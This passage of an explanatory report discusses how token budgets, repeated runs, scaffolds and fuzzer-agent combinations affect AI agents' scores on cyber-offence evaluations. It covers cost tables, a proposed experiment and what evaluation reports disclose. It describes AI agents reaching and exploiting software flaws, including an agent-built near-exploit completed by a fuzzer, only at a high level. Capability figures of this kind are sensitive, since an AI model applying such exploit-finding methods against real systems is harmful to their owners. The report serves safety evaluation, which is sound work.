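Ten short runs helped most on questions that a model can answer without tools. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent has to explore and change files, the ten runs added 6 and 3 percentage points, and only near the highest token limit. If 4 million tokens were split across ten runs on Terminal-Bench, each run would get 400,000, which is often too few to finish the task.

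Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into short runs on all five benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Starting again helps less when a model can detect and correct its own mistakes.

These figures may overstate the benefit of parallel runs, because the two arrangements had the same total token limit but may have used different numbers of tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the agent got no feedback, 92% of runs stopped early because the model kept repeating its answer, and the other 8% used up their tokens. Ten runs with a limit of 3 million tokens each may therefore have used more in total than one run with a limit of 30 million, which could explain part of the gain.

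McFadyen and colleagues did not compare one long run with several shorter ones on the cyber tasks. AISI could probably do so without new runs, by comparing one of its existing 50-million-token runs with five cut off at 10 million tokens.

The capability curve alone doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from budget. In AISI's hypothetical example, the model would succeed about 12% of the time at 5 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every task has an independent 12% chance of success on each 5-million-token run, ten runs would solve about 73% of the tasks. If the model always solves the same tasks, ten runs would still solve only 12%, compared with 30% for one 50-million-token run.

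### What a mixture adds

Rerunning an agent helps when it failed through bad luck, but does little when it fails for the same reason every time, for instance because it can't work out the input format. A different model or method may not have that problem.

The two simple patching agents ran the same model in different scaffolds, and using the second scaffold patched few additional flaws. Claude Code patched 33 flaws and MultiRetrieval 31, for a combined total of only 36 distinct flaws. If their successes had been unrelated, the total would have been about 48. Some flaws are easier for any agent, so two different models would also overlap, though perhaps less.

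Fuzzers and language models have more distinct strengths. Gondar, the system behind Team Atlanta's Java results, runs both at once. Its agents look for sinks, which are sensitive operations such as running a system command, and write inputs meant to reach and exploit them. The agents also exchange inputs with the fuzzer, Jazzer. Seven of the 54 flaws turned up only when the two worked together. For one of these, in ZooKeeper, an agent built an archive that was almost a working exploit, and Jazzer's random changes completed it. Running the agent alone ten times might not have produced a working exploit, because every run could have stopped at the same point.

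The finalists' pooled results also suggest that using different systems helps. Team Atlanta had 43 accepted proofs, each for a different flaw, while the seven teams together found 79 flaws and spent 3.4 times as much. Part of that difference comes from the POI challenges that Team Atlanta missed, which contained 11 known flaws. Nobody ran Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, several times on the same challenges, so it isn't clear how many of the other flaws it would have found on later attempts.

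Several companies argue for spending a budget on many cheap agents instead of one expensive one. Aikido found that eight agents using GPT-5.4-mini sometimes outperformed one using GPT-5.5 at about the same cost, though it acknowledges that smaller models usually raise more false alarms. Hacktron reports that repeated runs of smaller models can find more per dollar in most applications, but its benchmark was based on two flaws in one program. Both companies sell systems built around this approach. They also change the model as well as the number of runs, so their claims concern a different trade-off from the one McFadyen and colleagues measured.

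### The same model in different scaffolds

The evaluation of Gondar comes closest to a controlled test of an engineered system. Team Atlanta ran Gondar with seven models on the same 54 flaws and also removed parts of it one at a time.

| Set-up | Flaws exploited | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 3 cores for 12 hours | 8 | — |
| Jazzer alone, 50 cores for 24 hours | 8 | $3,264 |
| Gondar with GPT-5-nano | 27 | $182 |
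| Gondar with GLM-5 | 35 | $392 |
| Gondar with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 to 41 | About $2,400 to $3,100 |

Adding the agents mattered more than which model ran them. The cheapest version found 19 more flaws than Jazzer, for about one-eighteenth of the cost of the large fuzzing run. Switching from the cheapest model to the best added another 14 flaws. Going from GLM-5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro added the last six, for roughly $2,000 to $2,700, or $340 to $450 each, compared with an average of $11 per flaw for GLM-5.

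Removing the agent that writes exploits cut the number of flaws exploited from 37 to 18. Removing the one that searches for ways to reach sinks cut the number reached from 42 to 29. Both agents therefore contributed, though removing either one presumably also reduced token use.

The most important comparison here is between Gondar and a plain agent with the same model and budget. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), the paper on Gondar, includes an agent of this kind among its baselines. All the baselines fall well below Gondar in Team Atlanta's chart, but the team's post does not give the plain agent's cost. If that agent stopped after a few dollars, budget could still explain part of the gap. Team Atlanta also built both the system and the benchmark, which includes 20 flaws from the competition and 15 that the team planted, so a test on someone else's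 flaws would be fairer.

A more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. In Lu and Chen's CyberGym comparison, the cheapest of three scaffolds running the same model caused the most crashes. All three were fairly simple single-agent designs, so the result doesn't show how a system with many specialised agents would compare.

Revelio uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to suggest possible flaws and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 to confirm them. Scanning nine projects took about 24,000 model calls and cost roughly $300, or about $33 per project. Team Atlanta spent about 17 times as much on models per competition challenge. Revelio found real flaws, so finding some doesn't require a large budget. *Revelio* presents this result as evidence that the scaffold matters as much as the model, but the low cost can't show that without a comparison with a plain agent on the same nine projects.

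Xint also reserves the strongest models for certain jobs, such as deciding whether a suspected flaw is real, and uses cheaper ones to gather information. The company claims that its system, running on ordinary Opus and GPT models, reproduced findings that Anthropic had made with Mythos Preview. Even if that is right, a flaw is easier to find once somebody has shown that the codebase contains one. The result would be evidence that the scaffold matters more than the model only if Xint's system had no such help and a budget similar to Anthropic's.

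Xint has also promised the right kind of comparison in *What Does a Bug Actually Cost?*, a webinar scheduled for 30 September 2026. It would compare commercial models in light and mature scaffolds by the share of flaws found per dollar and per hour, and would cover the value of combining several systems. The announcement gives no figures.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

*OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a common framework for running the finalists' systems outside the competition, which already makes a better test possible. The framework can limit what each system spends on models and let different systems exchange inputs. Its developers moved Atlantis to the framework and used it to find ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

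Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of four agent frameworks and five newer models on 63 crashes from the competition's final. This design can help separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, but only for patching, because the agents received the crashing input.

A test of discovery would need new flaws, because recent models may have seen the competition's challenges in training. Suppose an evaluator plants three flaws in each of 20 codebases, for a total of 60, about as many as the competition had. Each set-up below gets $500 per codebase for model calls and processors, and runs three times.

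| Set-up | Model | Scaffold | How it spends the $500 | Clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | Plain agent | One long run | None |
| B | New | Plain agent | Ten runs of $50 | None |
| C | New | Plain agent with a fuzzer | One long run | None |
| D | New | Full cyber reasoning system | As the system chooses | None |
| E | Old | Plain agent | One long run | None |
| F | Old | Full cyber reasoning system | As the system chooses | None |
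| G | New | Plain agent | One long run | The code change |
| H | New | Full cyber reasoning system | As the system chooses | The code change |

Comparing what A had found after $2 with what it had found after $500 would measure the effect of more tokens. B minus A would give the effect of parallel attempts, C minus A the effect of the fuzzer, and D minus C the effect of everything else in the engineered system. Comparing A with E would show what a newer model adds to a plain agent, and comparing D with F would show what it adds to the full system. G and H would show how much each scaffold gains from a clue.

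D would also need separate runs with a small budget. Atlantis divides its budget among its parts before it starts, so stopping a $500 run after it has spent $50 doesn't show what the system would do with a $50 budget.

At the full limit, the eight set-ups would cost $240,000, about two-thirds of what the seven finalists spent. A pilot could start with just A and D for $60,000, which would be enough to show whether an engineered system beats a plain agent at the same cost.

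Budget might still not account for a single, fixed share of the advantage. Gondar's seven joint discoveries needed both the agents and the fuzzer, so crediting them to either one would be arbitrary. Budget and scaffold can interact in the same way. For example, a plain agent might waste most of a $500 budget that a system with better memory would use productively. The evaluator would then have to report the effect of a larger budget separately for each scaffold.

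An experiment with sixty flaws could detect only large effects. If two set-ups each find about half of them, the margin of error on the difference is around 11 flaws, assuming the flaws are independent and each set-up is run once. Comparing the set-ups flaw by flaw and averaging three runs would reduce the margin. The experiment could distinguish a system that finds 40 flaws from one that finds 20, but probably not 34 from 30.

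## How should an evaluator choose and report a budget?

No single budget suits every purpose, so an evaluator should first decide whose ability the test is meant to estimate. A limit of 2.5 million tokens can show what a hobbyist could do for a few dollars, but says much less about a criminal group with a few thousand. A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Name the actor.
2. Estimate the most that actor would plausibly spend on one target.
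3. Run the model up to that amount, and record the score at several smaller budgets too.
4. Check whether the score is still rising at the end.
5. If it is, report the result as a lower bound.

AISI recommends the last three steps in some form, as do McFadyen and colleagues, who also want evaluators to justify their choices based on the goal of the test or the kind of actor it represents.

### What would this actor spend?

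An attacker has little reason to spend more than the attack is worth, or more than a human expert would charge for it. METR (2026) calls the budget at which people become more cost-effective than agents the "expenditure horizon". METR illustrated the idea with a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, but the idea also helps to set an upper limit on an attacker's likely spending.

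An expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range. At Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour, that would cost $1,440, about as much as 17 agent runs at $85 each. An attacker who could hire such an expert would save money with the model only if it succeeded more often than once in 17 runs. Criminals may struggle to hire experts, though, and could be willing to pay more for a model.

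The estimate should cover everything the actor pays for. In a separate note on capability metrics, METR (2026) recommends including the cost of running experiments, which for a bug hunter would mean the cost of the processors used for fuzzing. An attacker can also pay to improve the agent before the attack. Princeton CITP's *The “Bubble” of Risk* reports that eight hours on a high-end graphics processor, costing about $36, raised an agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks by over 40%. An evaluator who varies only the token limit would miss that gain.

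A budget for one target can also pay for several runs. Someone with $1,000 to spend across several targets can stop early on a hopeless one and spend the rest on a promising one, while most evaluations allow the same amount for every task. METR points out that these are different uses of a budget, so results can differ even when average spending is equal.

### Should the agent know its budget?

An evaluator can cheaply measure performance at several budgets from one set of long runs, but this works best if the agent doesn't know its limit. METR argues that agents should know their limit, because anyone would plan a day's work differently from a week's, but says the size of the effect is unclear.

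An agent told it has 50 million tokens may spend the first 2.5 million exploring, so its score at that point would understate what it could do with a budget of 2.5 million. An evaluator can check this with a separate set of runs in which the agent is told it has only 2.5 million tokens. Five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $500, based on the earlier worked example's estimate of about $1.40 a run.

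### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for its tests by checking whether a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve in at least two independent runs, has stopped rising. Above that budget, a failure would reflect the model and its scaffold more than the budget. The overall success rate is less suitable for this check because it can keep rising as the model solves the same tasks more reliably.

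An evaluator can find the minimum adequate budget only by testing beyond it. Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a minimum established for one model may be too low for the next. Results that stay flat as the budget grows can also be misleading, since full completions of The Last Ones stay at zero up to 30 million tokens.

Counting completed steps shows how far a model got before it failed, but not always why it failed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step counts whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

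### Forecasting expensive runs from cheap ones

*Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (Cerruti, May 2026) argues that a model that looks safe in a limited test may be unsafe when attackers spend more and adapt their methods. Cerruti wants safety claims to state how much attacker effort they cover. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Brown similarly proposed that AI companies' preparedness frameworks, which are policies for handling dangerous capabilities, should account for realistic high-budget use.

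Any projection beyond the tested budgets depends on the assumed shape of the curve. AISI's hypothetical model, which succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, shows how much this assumption matters. All four curves below pass through those two points.

| Assumption | 10 million tokens | 250 million | 1.25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success levels off at 50 million | — | 30% | 30% |
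| Each doubling adds the same number of points | 17.5% | 42.5% | 55% |
| Each doubling multiplies the odds of success equally | 13% | 55% | 78% |
| Each doubling multiplies the success rate equally | 12% | 73% | Over 100% |

METR describes the second and fourth patterns as common, though a success rate can't follow the fourth indefinitely. The third and fourth differ by only about one point at 10 million tokens, too little to detect with 355 runs, but by 18 points at 250 million. Results at small token budgets may therefore fit several curves that differ widely at large ones.

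Forecasters also have to assume that models can use the extra tokens. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that the largest useful token budget has grown over time, so newer models may keep improving beyond the budget at which older ones plateaued. METR cites research in which the share of problems solved at least once kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check to identify the correct answer, however, common methods of choosing one stopped improving after several hundred attempts. A projection for crashes, which are easy to recognise, may therefore not hold for flaws in a program's logic.

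AISI is developing forecasting methods but still lists their reliability as an open question. It could test them without new runs by fitting a curve to the first 5 million tokens of its existing runs, predicting the score at 50 million and comparing the prediction with the actual result.

### What an evaluation costs

The table below uses AISI's reported costs for narrow-task runs with a 50-million-token limit and its later cost estimates for range runs. The range-run estimates vary widely by model.

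| Test of one model | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks, at the average cost | 355 | $10 | $3,550 |
| Narrow tasks, if every run cost the maximum | 355 | $60 | $21,300 |
| The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | $85 | $850 |
| The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 | 10 | $46 | $460 |
| The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10 | $1.19 | $12 |

Evaluating one model would cost $4,400 if the narrow tasks ran at their average cost and the ten range runs were charged at Opus prices. Team Atlanta spent $29,400 on model calls in the AI Cyber Challenge final, enough to evaluate six models. If every narrow run cost the maximum, the total for one model would be $22,150, about three-quarters of what Team Atlanta spent. These totals leave out staff, computers and the cost of building the tests.

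In April 2026, the writer Drew Breunig published a much higher estimate of $12,500 for one attempt at The Last Ones with Claude Mythos Preview. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) explains that this figure prices all 100 million tokens as output, at $125 per million, although most are input tokens, which are cheaper. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times those of Opus, so Crosley estimates that a run costs a few hundred dollars.

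An evaluation's cost grows mainly through repeated runs. If a model completes a cyber range in three of ten runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 80 runs, or $6,800 at $85 each, for that cyber range alone.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or has stopped changing. In AISI's tests, it saved 57% to 97% of planned runs without affecting the scores. Those tests used public benchmarks, such as mathematics and science questions. AISI expects smaller savings when an evaluator plans fewer runs, so an evaluation with only five runs per task has little to cut. The tool requires more data when the success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be what the evaluator is looking for.

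Many evaluators work with less money per run. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a public leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or about $1.84 each. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers also now get far less time to study new models. Evaluators who can't afford long runs on every task could reserve them for the tasks the model fails at a low limit, as long as they disclose this in the report.

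### Do large budgets describe only rich attackers?

Many individuals could afford a budget of 100 million tokens, which costs about $85 with Opus 4.6. The objection that large budgets show what only wealthy attackers can do is fair when a test costs thousands of dollars per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing at both low and high budgets, to measure what both poorly funded and well-funded attackers can do.

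More attackers can also afford a given attack as prices fall. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens in April 2026. By October, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 cost $10 and $50, so the same money bought two and a half times as many tokens. A score measured at a budget that seems extravagant today may soon reflect what an ordinary attacker can do.

Comparability is a stronger objection. McFadyen and colleagues recommend addressing it by comparing models at equal budgets across a wide shared range. A low token limit is sometimes enough to rank models. AISI matched open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models of similar ability at 2.5 million tokens, and the matches stayed the same at 50 million tokens on a larger set of tasks.

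Models given equal token budgets can cost very different amounts to run. A run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model makes less progress in each. Equal token budgets are reasonable for tracking technical progress, but equal dollar budgets are better for judging which model an attacker would choose. An evaluator who records both tokens and dollars can make either comparison from the same runs.

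### What a report must state

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that a score depends on the full procedure, including how the evaluator divides the budget, stops runs and combines answers. For a cyber evaluation, a reader needs at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tokens | The limit and the amount used, and whether the count includes cached input, reasoning and any helper models |
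| Steps and time | The limit on each, including time limits on single commands |
| Attempts | The number per task, and whether the score is an average or the best of several |
| Feedback | Whether the agent learns that an answer is wrong and can try again |
| Compaction | When the scaffold shortens the history, and how |
| Tools | The software, processors and internet access available to the agent |
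| Model | The exact version, provider, reasoning setting and safeguards |
| Cost | The average and highest cost per run, the total, and the date of the prices |
| Endings | The share of failed runs that hit each limit, and any other reason for stopping |

The last item is easy to leave out, but it helps a reader judge whether a low score calls for a larger budget or for a better scaffold or stopping rule.

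### Who asks for this information?

Official guidance covers only part of the list. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out good practice agreed by a group of ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. It tells evaluators to report the reasoning setting and to document the provider, safeguards, number of trials and method of combining them. Its recommendations don't specifically include reporting a token limit or the cost of a run. Tests of agents are outside its scope, although the network says many of the practices apply to them. The document refers readers to AISI for more on larger budgets.

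The US standards agency NIST goes further in its draft AI 800-2, which covers agents as well as language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. One response, *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, praises the draft for covering token, time and cost limits and rules for stopping an agent. NIST describes the practices as voluntary. The International Network was still linking to the draft in July.

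The International Network says the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible. Reproducing an agent's score requires knowing when the evaluator stopped it, so the code gives developers a reason to disclose their limits. AISI says leading providers are beginning to adopt better reporting practices, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety reports from September 2026 still did not include token counts for the limits on their cyber tests.
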